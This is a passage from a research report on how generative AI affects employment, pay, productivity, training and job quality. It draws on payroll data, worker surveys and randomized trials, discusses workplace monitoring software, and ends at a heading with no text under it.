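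National surveys show a much smaller gap than the ADP records. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and 13 points in the ADP sample. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% probably overstates what has happened nationally.

Humlum and Vestergaard have data that most of these studies lack on whether each workplace encourages its staff to use chatbots. Young people's share of employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere. Allowing for the margin of error, those workplaces could account for at most 0.14 points of the fall. But some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and that decline would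 not depend on whether their staff already used it.

AI probably explains part of the American decline. The main evidence is that the gap kept growing long after the other shocks had passed. Nobody has yet shown how much of the decline AI explains, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early signs, not as estimates of AI's effect.

### Do better jobs carry more of the risk?

Occupations exposed to AI tend to involve well-paid work with information, where quality jobs are more common, so in that sense better jobs carry more risk. But in the payroll data, experienced workers in these occupations have kept their jobs, and the losses have fallen on young people trying to enter them.

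If AI keeps enough young people out of exposed occupations, it could widen the AJQS gap in job quality between AI users and never-users without improving any job. For example, a graduate who would once have become a junior analyst might now work in a café. In the survey, she would probably count as someone who never uses AI and does not have a quality job. The ADP figures make this effect at least possible, because the number of young workers grew in less exposed occupations while it fell in the exposed ones.

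Experience may also give less protection to people without degrees. In occupations with few graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in exposed and less exposed work diverged for workers up to age 30, not just the youngest. Tellers, file clerks and receptionists are among the workers with fairly high exposure whose jobs cannot easily move online.

Eighteen percent of employees think they are likely to lose their job to AI or automation within five years, and Gallup found that the share is 23% in organisations that have adopted AI. Frequent AI users are also more likely than other employees to expect this. However, another Gallup analysis suggests that people who rarely use AI are more vulnerable to losing their jobs. Both findings could be true, since people who use AI every day see what it can do, while those who rarely use it may work for employers that are struggling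 for other reasons.

According to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), about 3% of 1,250 employed adults in a poll said they had lost a job because of AI between 2023 and 2026, 6% said they had moved into a role that AI created, and 9% said they had received a promotion linked to AI. The poll left out anyone who had lost a job and not found another, so the true share of losses must be somewhat higher. It also could not count people whom an employer never hired.

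### Whether saved time has reached pay

Most people who use generative AI say it saves them time, but there is little sign of this in their pay. In Denmark, 97.7% of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that chatbots had not affected their earnings. Across all users, the average reported effect was between zero and 0.5%, depending on occupation and employer, which is about a tenth as large as the time savings they reported. These answers agree with the pay registers and make it unlikely that large gains for some users are cancelling out equally large losses for others.

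The more recent American payroll data show much the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between more and less exposed occupations up to June 2026. In exposed jobs, pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed with the same employer, while starting pay grew slightly faster for older new hires. The records may miss some gains because they leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are often a large part of pay in well-paid exposed occupations.

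In the Danish survey, 85% of users spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Employers have little reason to pay more for saved time they don't know about, but these answers suggest that workers don't usually keep that time for an easier day. AI has also created work for people who don't use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new tasks because of AI, mostly checking for and dealing with students' use of it.

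## Controlled experiments on who gains from AI

Danish chatbot users already earned more than their colleagues before ChatGPT existed, so even years of records leave some doubt about whether a difference comes from the tool or from the people who chose to use it. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the tool at random. Suppose 200 clerks want an AI assistant, and a lottery gives it to 100 of them. Both groups should then contain about the same number of ambitious people and people with good managers. If the clerks with the assistant finish 12 reports a day and the others finish 10, the assistant is the likely cause.

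A company can get a similar comparison by giving some staff a tool in March and the rest in June. In April and May, the staff still waiting show how the first group would have performed without it. This works only if the order is unrelated to how well people were going to perform anyway.

People with access to a tool may not use it, so researchers distinguish between the effect of access and the effect of use. Suppose access raises a group's average output by 3%, but only a quarter of the group uses the tool and access doesn't change the output of the rest. The average effect on users is then 3% divided by 0.25, or 12%.

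### The early results: beginners gained most

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT in January and February 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, and paid them to complete two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and received guidance on using it. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so both groups had the same inconvenience.

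On the second task, people without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes, and people with it took 11 minutes less. Experienced professionals graded the work without knowing who had access to ChatGPT, and gave the ChatGPT group grades about 18% higher.

With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task improved their grades by one to two points on a seven-point scale and finished about ten minutes sooner. People who had done well saved about as much time but got about the same grades as before. This pattern, in which AI helps less skilled workers in a job more than the most skilled, is called skill levelling. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 among people without ChatGPT and 0.14 among those with it, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

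This levelling is less impressive given how participants worked. A third of the group with access reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and most of the others made only light changes. Their work got no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output. If a strong writer and a weak writer both submit ChatGPT's draft, their grades will converge even if the weak writer has learned nothing. An employer could then give the weak writer better assignments or decide that it needs neither of them.

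*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents doing their normal jobs. Most were in the Philippines, and they answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, the software company they worked for introduced an assistant, based on a GPT model, that suggested replies agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session. Only two people ran these sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times.

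Managers chose the order in which agents got the AI assistant, and the agents they chose were already better than average. Before getting it, these agents resolved 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. With adjustments only for month and location, access appeared to raise output by 24%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents with their own earlier records and adjusted for experience, the estimate fell to 15%. More than a third of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences between agents and from growing experience, even though everyone had the same job.

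The company had also run a small pilot that gave the assistant to 22 agents chosen at random. They improved by a similar amount, but the researchers compared them with other colleagues because they could not identify the original comparison group.

The gains again went mainly to weaker workers. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more. New agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The developers had trained the assistant partly on the conversations of top agents, so beginners probably learned those agents' methods from it. The top agents themselves had little to learn from it. Their customers became slightly less satisfied.

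This study also provides rare evidence about job quality. After agents got the assistant, customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager, and fewer new agents quit. The AJQS counts respectful treatment as part of job quality, so AI seems to have improved at least one part of these jobs. Bonuses, mostly for speed and resolved issues, made up an estimated 20% to 40% of agents' pay, so faster agents may have earned more, but the researchers had no individual pay records to check.

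### Levelling in later experiments

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a larger test in January and February 2024, which Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action*. The company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents, chosen at random. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. All 5,940 agents had been in the job for less than a year.

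The average gains were much smaller than at the software company. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about six seconds, and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. One reason may be that Alibaba's rules limit what an agent can offer. An assistant can help an agent explain the refund policy sooner, but it can't authorise a bigger refund.

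The differences between agents were much larger. Ratings rose by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings and fell by 0.28 points among the fifth with the highest. The top agents' customers also came back with the same problem slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the top agents' routines. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly when they used the assistant.

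The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The effect on the second-best fifth was too small to detect. If it was zero, the simple average of the five groups would be a gain of about 0.16 points, nearly four times the overall effect. Either the weakest agents account for little of the data or the estimates for the extreme groups are too large. Ratings also tend to rise after an unusually bad month and fall after an unusually good one, with or without AI, and a comparison between agents is accurate only if it removes that movement completely.

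These experiments compare people who already have the same job, whereas the AJQS gap is mostly between people in different jobs, often with different levels of education. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the survey's question. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 Argentine adults received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, such as one at a cafeteria. They had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. A random half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

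The less educated participants had finished high school but completed less than half of a further qualification. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher, so its average member outscored roughly 71% of the less educated group. Access to AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.83 in the more educated group, which narrowed the gap to 0.14, about a quarter of its original size.

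Cruces and colleagues used another AI model to grade the answers, which could have favoured answers written with AI. However, two economics students graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had the assistant, and gave similar grades. About 13% of the group without access seem to have used AI against the rules, so the true effects are probably somewhat larger than the estimates.

AI can narrow an education gap only if the task produces one. *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in an experiment with British adults. According to Cruces and colleagues, in a later version of that work, more educated participants working without AI did no better than less educated ones. The Argentine task was designed to be hard for people without much education, so it is a good test of whether AI can narrow the gap but a poor guide to how often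 it does so in ordinary work.

### When stronger performers gain more

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on running a business, a much less defined task than answering an email. The trial ran from May to November 2023 and measured the revenues and profits of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, including food sellers, farmers and car-wash owners. Half of them got a business adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. Eighty percent of the entrepreneurs had never used a generative AI tool, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

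In their published results, Otis and colleagues found no clear average effect on revenues or profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but followed different parts of it.

The adviser might tell a café owner to cut prices, advertise or add a new dish. An owner who knows her customers may see that a price cut would only lose money, while a less experienced owner may try it. Support agents also have to judge the assistant's suggestions, but a bad reply affects one chat, while a bad pricing decision can affect months of sales. This probably explains much of the difference between Kenya and the call centres, though the entrepreneurs also had less experience with AI and worked without managers.

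Skill at a task may also matter less than skill at using AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject on their own with either traditional resources or a language model. Access to the model improved average performance. The size of the gain depended on how well participants could get useful answers from the model and check them, not on their grades or earlier knowledge. Those who did this poorly gained little or did worse.

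Whether AI helped consultants depended on the task. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the research, describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks the model could do well, consultants with AI worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% better, and the weaker consultants improved most. On a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI performed 19 percentage points worse than those without, apparently because they trusted confident but wrong answers. Newer models can do more tasks well, but their users still need to notice when an answer is wrong.

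Results are mixed on whether AI helps less experienced or more experienced programmers more. In three trials with nearly 5,000 developers, Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. At Google, AI tools cut the time per task by 21%, and more experienced developers benefited more. Imas suggests that experienced developers may be better at checking the generated code.

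Levelling has therefore still appeared in some tests with newer models, but it depends on the work. It appears most reliably when the task is short and well defined, everyone has the same assistant, and the assistant's first answer is usually good. Knowledge and experience matter more when workers must choose between suggestions or find hidden errors. Researchers have tested levelling far less thoroughly with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that earlier productivity research tested tools that complete text or hold conversations.

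### Quality, originality and learning

AJQS respondents who use AI reported finding more creative solutions as well as working faster. Noy and Zhang's experiment gives this some support. Graders rated work done with ChatGPT as more original, and the increase was about as large as in their other grades. But they graded each piece separately, so ten press releases could each have seemed original even if they closely resembled one another. In the customer-support study, the conversations of strong and weak agents became more alike after the AI assistant was introduced, which may be welcome in technical support but less so in advertising.

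Ju and Aral had 2,310 participants make ads with either another person or an AI, then ran the ads and counted how many people clicked on them. According to Imas, each worker in the human-AI teams was about 73% more productive at writing the text, but pairs of people made better images. The images came from older tools than those available now, so the image result may already be out of date.

Higher output can also hide lower quality. In the trials by Cui and colleagues, developers with an AI assistant completed more tasks, but the success rate of their attempts to turn code into a working program was 5.5 percentage points lower. Their code may have been worse, or they may have been testing unfinished code more often. A manager could not tell which from the number of completed tasks alone.

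The AJQS counts opportunities to learn as part of a good job, and the customer-support agents seem to have learned from their AI assistant. When a software fault cut off its suggestions, they still worked faster than they had before they got the assistant, especially if they had followed its advice closely.

Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner and scored 50% on a later quiz, while those without it scored 67%. Engineers who asked the AI to explain ideas did better on the quiz than those who handed it the whole task. The title of a 2026 study of AI agents, *(Im)Paired Programming: Coding Agents Improve Productivity but Harm Understanding*, describes a similar trade-off.

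Effort may explain why the results differ. In Argentina, participants answered follow-up questions without AI straight after the task. Among less educated people, those who had used the assistant scored slightly higher (0.17 standard deviations) than those who had not. Among heavy AI users, those who worked hard on the task did much better on these questions than those who put in little effort. Both groups did well on the original task, so a manager could not tell from the finished work who had learned something. A few questions straight after a task are also weak evidence of what people remember a month later.

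### How well workers estimate the time they save

Most worker surveys rely on people's own estimates of the time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared such estimates with recorded times. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task.

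Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This may be because waiting for an answer feels easier than writing code, even when it takes longer.

When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025, it no longer found a slowdown. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits an estimated 4% faster. Both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true gains are larger, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had withheld some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

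For example, a developer might have one task that AI would shorten from 20 hours to two, and another that takes three hours with or without AI. If she submits only the second, the trial records no benefit from AI. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so it was hard to measure how long each task took. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others from taking part. METR is now considering shorter trials, fixed tasks and observation of ordinary work.

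*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the new data and estimated that AI sped up tasks by 6% overall, and by 12% where developers had expected it to shorten the task substantially. Workers may therefore be better at judging where AI helps than how much time it saves.

Managers may overestimate the gains too. Imas describes a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives who perceived much larger productivity gains than their companies' revenue implied, though revenue may take longer to rise. Neither this survey nor METR's trial shows that workers in other jobs overestimate by as much as the 16 developers did. A clerk who fills in the same form every day knows much better how long it takes without AI than a programmer who never solves quite the same problem twice.

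### Why experiments and surveys seem to disagree

In many experiments, less skilled workers gain most from AI, but in surveys, educated and well-paid workers save the most time. Both can be true, because experiments compare people who all have the same tool and usually the same task, while surveys also include people who have no access to AI or little use for it.

A hypothetical example shows how both patterns can hold at once. It uses the AJQS's estimated shares of weekly AI users, but the hours saved are made up, with users in other jobs saving more.

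| Group | Share using AI | Hours saved per user | Hours saved per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality jobs | 36% | 2 | 0.72 |
| Other jobs | 22% | 3 | 0.66 |
| Other jobs, if use were equal | 36% | 3 | 1.08 |

The average time saved across all workers in a group is the share who use AI multiplied by the average hours each user saves. Users in other jobs save 50% more time each, but workers in quality jobs still save slightly more on average because more of them use AI. For the two averages to be equal, users in other jobs would have to save 36/22, or about 1.6, times as much time as users in quality jobs.

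In the Argentine experiment, access to the assistant raised the scores of less educated participants about 1.5 times as much as those of more educated participants, and the two groups used it at similar rates. In the American survey by Lazer and colleagues, however, workers with a graduate degree are about 2.5 times as likely as high school graduates to use AI at least monthly. If each high school graduate who used AI gained 1.5 times as much as each user with a graduate degree, the average gain across all high school graduates would still be about 60% of the average across all workers with graduate degrees. This calculation is an illustration, since test scores and hours are different measures and the education groups differ between the two studies, but it shows that unequal use can outweigh larger gains for less educated users.

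Even among Americans who use AI, high school graduates are somewhat less likely to save an hour a week. The Argentine results do not contradict this, because everyone in that experiment had a task that suited AI.

When workers have the same job and the same AI tool, those who most need help may use it more. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated fifth of agents used the assistant in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for the highest-rated fifth.

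Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments can also miss inequality within a profession. A junior lawyer drafts memos, while a partner advises clients. An experiment that asks both to draft a memo may find that AI helps the junior more, but in a real firm AI might make the partner more productive and leave the junior with less to do. An experiment that gives workers an AI tool also cannot show whether an employer would stop assigning the task to a person.

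AI could instead open better jobs to people who lack the usual qualifications. If a bookkeeper can do more of an accountant's work with AI, an employer may promote her. Lichtinger notes that easier entry could also increase competition for well-paid jobs and hold down wages in them. The higher test scores in Argentina make such promotions more plausible, but employers would still have to accept those skills in place of a degree.

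The gains also look larger in experiments than in surveys. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined the results of many studies and estimated that AI raises productivity by an average of 17%. Bick and colleagues estimated from their survey that AI saves 2.2% of all work hours. A worker who produces 17% more per hour can finish the same work in about 14.5% less time. At that rate, AI would save 2.2% of all work hours if it assisted with about 15% of them, so the two estimates could both be right.

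### The jobs that experiments leave out

Most of these experiments involve writing, programming, consulting or customer support by chat. In these jobs, researchers can easily give a chatbot to a random half of the workers, and computers already record what they produce. The AJQS found that quality jobs were especially scarce in retail, warehousing, leisure and hospitality, where AI might schedule shifts, direct stock or monitor staff rather than draft text. Few trials show whether AI makes these workers more productive, and even fewer show whether it makes their jobs better.

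The Kenyan trial included small food businesses and car washes, but it tested advice for the owners and measured their revenues and profits, so it does not show what happened to workers such as car washers. Imas describes a Swedish breast cancer screening trial in which AI cut the number of scans radiologists had to read by 44% and helped them find more cancers. Radiologists are highly paid specialists, so the trial provides little evidence about what AI could do for a care assistant who helps patients wash and eat.

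Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond cite a study by Kanazawa and colleagues of a tool that suggests where taxi drivers are likely to find customers. It reduced the time drivers spent searching by 5%, and less skilled drivers benefited most. The tool was not generative AI, but the result suggests that AI can narrow the performance gap between less and more skilled workers outside offices when its advice is easy to follow.

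The trials also last only weeks or months, and employers may take longer to respond. A company whose support agents resolve 15% more issues could raise their pay, give them more time for each customer or replace fewer of those who leave. Each choice would affect the AJQS score differently. To find out which happens, researchers could randomly choose which shops or care homes receive an AI tool first, and ask staff at all of them about pay, schedules and workload before the rollout and a year later.

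## Training, employer support and workers' say over AI

In many experiments, everyone who received an AI tool also received the same introduction to it, but employers help some workers more than others. For the 2025 American Job Quality Study, Gallup asked employees about three kinds of training over the previous 12 months, and people with more education had received more of each.

| Education | On-the-job training in current tasks | Training in new skills that the employer offered or paid for | Career mentoring |
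|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| Some college | 56% | 40% | 23% |
| Associate degree | 60% | 43% | 22% |
| Bachelor's degree | 61% | 52% | 35% |
| Graduate degree | 62% | 59% | 39% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 12 points for current tasks but 27 points for new skills. Employers teach many people with little formal education to do their current job, but prepare far fewer of them for a different one. On-the-job training was also less common at small firms, reaching 41% of employees at firms with fewer than ten staff, compared with 63% at firms with 1,000 or more.

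These figures date from early 2025 and cover training in any skill. They show who is likely to get AI training, but not who has already had it.

### What workers report about AI training

*AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), from Jobs for the Future (JFF), asked about AI directly. It reports that 37% of workers had received AI training at work, compared with 31% of those without a four-year degree. But it also gives figures of 34% for women and 42% for men without such a degree. Both are above 31%, so 31% can hardly be the rate for the two groups together. The gap is in the same direction as in the AJQS, but its size is uncertain.

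The research firm AudienceNet questioned 3,020 people aged 16 and over for this survey between 28 November and 8 December 2025. It oversampled people without degrees, women, people of colour and people with criminal records, then weighted the answers to match the population.

According to JFF's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees* (2026), only 36% of workers have the training and resources they need to use AI, down from 45% a year earlier. These percentages match the combined shares of workers who said they felt somewhat prepared (19% in 2025 and 25% in 2024) or very prepared (17% in 2025 and 20% in 2024).

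The decline is therefore probably in workers' confidence. Over the same year, the share of workers whose employers offer AI training rose from its 2024 level of 31%. Workers can get more training and still feel less ready if the tools change quickly or their managers expect more, so the title criticizes employers more than the survey answers justify.

Among people who want to use AI more, 62% plan to experiment on their own and 53% plan to watch online tutorials or take informal courses. Only 9% of all respondents look to their employer for information about AI. The most common obstacle to learning more is lack of time (37%), followed by the cost of courses and tools (33%).

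Self-teaching could widen the gap between good and bad jobs. An analyst who controls her own day can spend half an hour trying out a chatbot on a spreadsheet, while a cashier with a queue has to learn at home, unpaid, and may have no use for it at work.

Students without a four-year degree, by contrast, are about as likely as students overall to use AI for their studies at least weekly (72% and 70% in JFF's survey). Colleges often supply tools and training, so this might mean that the education gap disappears when everyone has access. However, most undergraduates don't have a degree yet, so the 72% includes many future graduates.

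### Trials of training and encouragement

Global Relay's *ChatGPT use depends on employer restrictions and training, study finds* summarises early research by Humlum and Vestergaard on Danish workers. The workers saw a lot of potential in ChatGPT but blamed its slow uptake partly on employer restrictions and a lack of training. Fear of losing their jobs was a smaller obstacle. This is evidence of what workers think is stopping them, but someone who says she needs training may still not use ChatGPT after getting it.

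A trial can test that by offering the course to a random half of the staff. The customer-support study cannot separate the effect of the AI assistant from that of the training, because every agent who got the assistant also had to attend a three-hour session.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) starts from the view that most office and professional workers now have access to AI tools, and that fitting the tools into their work is the harder problem. In its field experiment, 388 employees of a large American retailer had the same AI tool, and only their instructions differed.

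*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* reports that employees required to use AI together in pairs, under a fixed procedure, produced far fewer documents, and of lower quality, than people who used it however they liked. Among employees whose training presented AI as a partner to think with, the best documents were better than the best from employees without that training. The paper cautiously describes both results as associations.

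If the training mainly improved work that was already near the top, it may have increased the differences between employees. The experiment also couldn't show whether training leads people who don't use AI to start using it, since every participant had the tool and a task to use it on.

Two newer trials address that question more directly. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026) is a registered trial of training and nudges (small prompts to change behaviour) in large companies, including among employees who have access to AI but do not use it routinely. *Making Workers AI Ready* (2026) is a trial by researchers in Milan, Pittsburgh and Ohio that runs until May 2027. Its premise is that many workers feel stressed or threatened by AI, which may slow its adoption.

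Until such trials produce results, the case that training would change who uses AI rests mostly on what workers say they need. The evidence on what a course should teach is somewhat better. Anand and Idan found that the benefit of a language model depended on skill in using it, which they define as a set of practical habits. These habits, which a one-hour tour of a chatbot's menus would not teach, include stating a precise goal in the request and checking the answer for accuracy, bias and relevance.

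### Managers, systems and the number of uses

Gallup puts more weight on the support employees get after training. Its *AI and Workplace Productivity* covers organisations that have adopted AI, where only 36% of employees strongly agree that their manager actively supports the team's use of AI. Of those employees, 78% use AI frequently, compared with 44% of the others. If manager support caused the whole difference, and every manager provided it, frequent use in these organisations would rise from about 56% to 78%.

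Manager support probably doesn't cause the whole difference. The manager of a software team has much more reason to promote AI than the manager of a cleaning crew, and programmers would use it more than cleaners regardless of their manager. A manager may also become enthusiastic because her staff have shown her what the tool can do.

The way people answer surveys may also exaggerate the link. Gallup reports that employees who strongly agree with the statement about their manager are 7.8 times more likely than others to strongly agree that AI lets them use their strengths more often. Some people choose "strongly agree" for almost everything, and that habit alone would produce a correlation between the two answers.

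The other condition most closely associated with frequent use is whether AI fits into existing systems. A good fit could plausibly increase use, because a clerk is more likely to use an assistant inside her invoicing program than one in a separate window. But companies find it easiest to add AI to work that people already do on a computer, and those employees would probably use it more anyway.

Gallup also found that AI users who use it for more purposes are more likely to report a productivity gain.

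| Number of work purposes | Report a positive effect on productivity |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 45% |
| 3 or 4 | 66% |
| 5 or 6 | 78% |
| 7 or more | 90% |

This pattern could arise even if no use of AI makes any other use more valuable. Suppose each use has a one-in-three chance of helping, whoever the user is, and people report a gain if at least one use helps. The chance of reporting a gain would then be 33% for someone with one use, 56% for someone with two, and 94% for someone with seven, a steeper rise than Gallup found. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find AI helpful for emails will try it on presentations.

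Comparing the same people over time would remove some of these problems. When Makridis did this to study employers' AI strategies, most of the difference in engagement disappeared. Gallup could go further by giving a randomly chosen half of a company's managers a course on supporting AI use, then comparing their teams with the other managers' teams six months later.

### How much say workers have over technology

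Fifty-five percent of employees in the 2025 AJQS had less influence over new technology than they thought they should have, which counts against a job in the survey's score. Of these employees, 28% were highly satisfied with their job, compared with 46% of those who had the influence they wanted.

The question covers more than AI, and similar differences appear on other subjects. Among employees who wanted more influence over pay, 31% reported high satisfaction, compared with 48% of the rest. For working conditions, the figures were 25% and 47%. The difference for technology (18 points) is about the same as for pay (17) and smaller than for working conditions (22), so much of it may come from having a generally good employer or a generally cheerful outlook rather than from technology itself.

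Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026), in *The Worker Voice Gap*, tested some of these explanations with the AJQS data. Both helped design the survey, and JFF sponsored the paper. After they adjusted for industry, occupation and many other worker and job characteristics, people with larger voice gaps were still less satisfied, more anxious and more likely to feel physically unsafe. The pattern is therefore probably not just due to some occupations being worse than others. Differences in mood could still explain it, as could bad managers who both ignore staff and make them anxious.

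Lack of influence over technology varies much less by education than lack of training does. Between 53% and 57% of employees at every level of education have a technology voice gap. Giving everyone more say might therefore improve many jobs but do little to narrow the difference between graduates and other workers. However, graduates could have more say than other workers and still be as likely to have a gap, because they also expect more.

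Differences between industries are slightly larger. Government employees are the most likely to want more influence over technology (60%), followed by people in retail, leisure and hospitality, social services and healthcare (all 59%). Gallup's overview of the 2026 AJQS doesn't update any of these figures.

JFF asked about consultation instead of influence, and 56% of workers said their employer had never consulted them about how AI tools are used in their work. The share was 70% among people with less than a year of experience but 48% among those with one to three years, so the lack of consultation has more to do with being new to work than with being young.

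The 56% is hard to interpret because only 38% of workers in the survey used AI at work. A roofer whose employer has no AI tools could truthfully say that nobody had consulted him about them. The survey also found that 24% of workers said they had served actively on an AI committee or similar group. That is equal to nearly two-thirds of the number who used AI at work, which is hard to believe unless many people counted ordinary team meetings.

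### Workers whom software manages

A warehouse worker may carry a device that directs her to the next shelf and times her on the way. If Gallup asks whether she uses AI at work, she may well answer "never", even if an AI system assigns her tasks all day. Gallup would then count her among the 54% in the AJQS who have not used it.

The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey has the same limitation. It asked people whether they use AI that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) points out that this question misses AI that runs in background processes, where workers don't notice it. The answers still had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of businesses that use AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country. They are therefore a good guide to where AI is used, though they don't reliably show whose work it controls.

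The 52% and 32% also leave out many drivers who get their jobs from an app, because they are contractors and those figures cover only employees. The Upjohn Institute's *New American Job Quality Study findings to be presented* (2026) reports that many self-employed people, especially independent contractors, lack control over their work.

#### How common monitoring and automated scheduling are

The first AJQS included a question on how much employers use technology to monitor performance. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, reports that 12% of employees said "a lot", 14% "some" and 16% "a little". Forty percent said there was none and 17% weren't sure.

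Managers report far more monitoring than workers do. Hertel-Fernandez cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 90% of American managers said they used software to monitor workers at least partly. The worker and manager surveys covered different workplaces and different kinds of monitoring, but part of the difference may be that workers don't know what their employer records.

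The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) draws on a July 2024 survey of 1,273 American workers. Sixty-eight percent reported some form of electronic monitoring. Thirty-four percent said an automated system sets their schedule at least some of the time, and 32% said one assigns their tasks.

Not all of this is AI, since an ordinary security camera counts as monitoring and a simple program can assign shifts by seniority. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how many workers know that AI manages them.

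Workers at all levels of pay and education reported monitoring at similar rates. Differences by race were larger. Fifty-two percent of Black workers and 46% of Hispanic workers said a computer sets their schedule at least some of the time, compared with 30% of White workers. Hertel-Fernandez attributes these differences to the occupations and industries people work in. Reports were especially common in transportation and healthcare support.

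#### Pace, injuries and autonomy

Among workers whose productivity is constantly monitored electronically, 46% said they work faster than is healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those never monitored. The figures were almost the same for automated task assignment (47% and 15%). Constantly monitored workers were also more likely to feel anxious at work (53% versus 41%) and to have had a work injury in the past year (9% versus 4%).

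The difference in pace is too large to dismiss, but the injury figures are based on only about 90 injured workers, 7 percent of the whole sample. Employers may also monitor some workers more closely because their work is already dangerous or fast. The differences remained after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for the characteristics of workers and workplaces, but such adjustments can't capture everything that makes one workplace riskier than another.

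Evidence from particular employers also supports this but is inconclusive. In a survey of nearly 1,500 Amazon warehouse workers, many reported injuries and pressure to work too fast. A Washington state agency cited Amazon after concluding that its practices, including productivity tracking, forced people to work at unsafe speeds, but a judge later cleared the company of those citations.

Workers also report less freedom in industries where such systems might direct them. In the 2025 AJQS, 71% of all employees agreed that they can decide how to do their work, compared with 63% in retail and transportation and 55% in warehousing. Software may be part of the reason, but warehouses had fixed procedures long before they had AI. A telecom technician told Gallup about a computer that tracks everyone's work: "Every little keystroke you make is micromanaged."

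The purpose of monitoring seems to matter as much as the amount. When employers use monitoring to protect workers or help them improve, it shows no link with poor health or anxiety. A hotel cleaner's panic button, for example, has to transmit her location to work. The link is much stronger when employers use monitoring to punish people or discourage them from discussing problems. However, anxious employees who distrust their managers may also be more likely to assume that monitoring is meant to catch them doing something wrong.

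Workers' overall view of new technology is more favourable. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 people in several countries and found that workers were more positive than negative about new technology's effect on their safety, autonomy, pay and job security. The question covered automation in general, including machines that take over heavy lifting, so workers can hold this view and still object to software that sets their pace.

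If the 2026 questionnaire kept the item on monitoring, AJQS researchers could compare four groups of employees, by whether they use AI and whether their employer tracks them closely. A low share of quality jobs among closely tracked employees who never use AI would suggest that some of the 20-point gap comes from how employers manage people rather than from a lack of AI tools.

### Four ways to narrow the gap

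#### Spread access and training

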